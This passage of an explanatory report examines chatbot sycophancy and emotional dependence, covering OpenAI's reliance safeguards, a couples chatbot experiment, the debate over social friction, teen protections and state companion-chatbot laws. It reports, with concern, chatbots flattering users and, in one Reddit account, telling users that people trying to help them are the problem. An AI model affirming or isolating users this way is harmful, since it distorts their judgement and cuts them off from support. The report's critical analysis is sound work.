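People can also turn off a setting when they most need it. A man who has set a chatbot to give honest criticism may turn that setting off after an argument with his wife. A delay before the change takes effect might help, but it would frustrate someone who has a good reason to want comfort right away.

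We found no experiment that let people adjust a chatbot's empathy and then tracked their reliance on it. The closest is Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which people chose between three chatbots, but those chatbots were not designed to differ in tone.

### Pointing people towards each other

A chatbot can also encourage users to talk to other people. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to do this when someone seems too attached to it. In the company's example, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to AI over real people that it is there to add to the good things people give him, not to replace them. It then asks why talking to it feels easier, which may help him think about the problem but also keeps him in the conversation.

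OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this is about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI says such rare cases are hard to count. If a detector flags 1,500 people in a million and 500 of them are flagged by mistake, it has wrongly flagged only 0.05% of all users, but a third of its cases are false. It may also miss real cases, so the true number could be higher or lower.

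The company reports three improvements from the update that month:

| Measure of replies about emotional reliance | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies in real conversations that fell short of OpenAI's rules | About 80% fewer |
| Replies in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations that followed the rules | 97%, up from 50% in the previous GPT-5 |
| Replies that clinicians judged undesirable | 42% fewer than with GPT-4o |

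All three describe what the model writes, and none shows that users called a friend or would miss ChatGPT less. Even the clinicians' ratings are uncertain, because the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health tests.

OpenAI has also made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the test checks whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. A model could pass and still be warm and agreeable enough to produce the small shifts that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, since those occurred in ordinary users who showed no obvious sign of a problem.

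In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measured what happened between people in an experiment with 36 couples, mostly in their twenties. Each couple joined a group chat with a chatbot, with the partners in different places. The chatbot asked both partners about a nearly perfect day, a dream they had never pursued, and something about themselves that others often miss.

The researchers randomly assigned 12 couples to each of three versions of a chatbot. The basic chatbot only asked the questions. The supportive one also explained why it was asking, offered choices and responded warmly to the answers. The third did all of this and then asked each partner to respond to the other. After the question about dreams, for example, it asked whether they could do or say something small to help the other feel more confident.

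People disclosed about equally with the two warm versions of the chatbot, and more than with the basic one. But they felt closer to their partner afterwards only with the version that asked partners to respond to each other. This fits the intimacy process model, since the chatbot's warmth helped people open up but did not replace a reply from the partner.

During the three questions that every couple answered, partners were warmer to each other with the supportive chatbot than with the basic one, although the paper's abstract suggests that only the third version got partners to support each other. Partners may have picked up the chatbot's manner, or they may have responded to deeper disclosures with more care.

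Couples who used the third version may also have grown closer because they had more time to talk. Their sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, compared with 73 for the supportive version and 42 for the basic one. The difference in closeness was slightly smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, and the analysis seems to have treated partners as independent even though they shared a conversation.

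The chatbot had other features that could limit reliance: it spoke only when someone called on it, and it passed questions about the relationship back to the couple. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure reliance on the chatbot or include a version in which people confided in it privately. The study also covered only pleasant subjects, so we don't know whether the method would work during a disagreement, such as one about money. And the method requires a partner who is willing to take part, which the loneliest users may not have.

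### The argument over friction

People who turn from chatbots back to each other will face interruptions, doubts and disagreement. The psychologist Anat Perry defends this friction in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* arguing that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgements and behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she grants that friction does not make us feel good. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that friction with others can be productive, and worries that people who avoid it will get worse at handling uncomfortable situations.

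Suppose a man complains to his sister that a colleague ignored him, and she asks whether he had answered the colleague's last three emails. He is annoyed, but he learns something about his own part in the problem, and next time he may think of it himself. An affirming chatbot would have spared him the annoyance, but he would not have learned this.

Disapproving replies led more people to apologise or admit fault in Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined disputes, which is some evidence that friction helps people take responsibility. An AI wrote those replies even when the label named a human, so a chatbot can evidently provide some friction itself. The claim that people lose social skills without friction remains untested, since three weeks is a short time for that to happen.

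Other people already get too much friction. In the Reddit study, some users wrote that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or calm down during an autistic meltdown, and some credited it with saving their lives. Many had experienced trauma or had nobody supportive around them. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concern, though both figures are rough estimates from counting words.

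These accounts are a good argument against making chatbots cold, but a weaker argument for sycophancy. A woman whose partner insults her every day needs to hear that this is not acceptable. Because that affirmation is warranted, a chatbot could give it without being sycophantic. But the chatbot can't check her account, and a man who calls every criticism from his wife abuse may describe his marriage in similar words and get the same support. One Reddit user described people who drift away from friends because ChatGPT keeps telling them that those trying to help are the problem.

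People whom a chatbot's affirmation has helped are more likely to defend it online than people who quietly became isolated, and neither group can know how they would have done with a sympathetic chatbot that sometimes disagreed. People with nobody to turn to can't get disagreement from friends, so it seems best for the chatbot to stay sympathetic and disagree when their own account gives grounds for it.

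### Breaks, rules for teenagers and the law

Time limits are easier to apply than limits on affirmation, because a company doesn't have to judge who is right in a quarrel. ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. Parents can also use its Quiet Hours setting to block a teenager's access at certain times, according to Elgan (2026) in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*.

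The best evidence from users is for a much stricter limit, the two-week break from AI, which left Zhao and colleagues' participants slightly less lonely. A reminder that someone can dismiss in a second will probably do less. Limiting long sessions also misses much of the problem, since separation distress grew among participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial even though each conversation lasted only five to ten minutes.

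OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users under 18, OpenAI also trains it to refuse romantic role-play and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The teen version of ChatGPT, introduced in August 2026, must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan argues that OpenAI could do the same for adults and chooses not to. Kirk and colleagues' results give some support for doing so, since simulated emotion was part of the style that increased attachment, but they did not test removing it on its own.

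Announced protections don't always work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but testers who discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent triggered no alerts. Some protections also got worse with the new version.

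The law requires less than OpenAI's own rules. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human, for users of all ages.

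Neither law, as enacted, limits how affirming a chatbot may be or requires companies to measure dependence. Most people in these experiments already knew they were talking to an AI and felt understood anyway, so the reminders would have given them no new information. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every night would never reach the three-hour mark. Lawmakers could get better evidence by requiring large companies to assign some consenting users to a less affirming version for several months and publish how often both groups turn to the chatbot and to other people.
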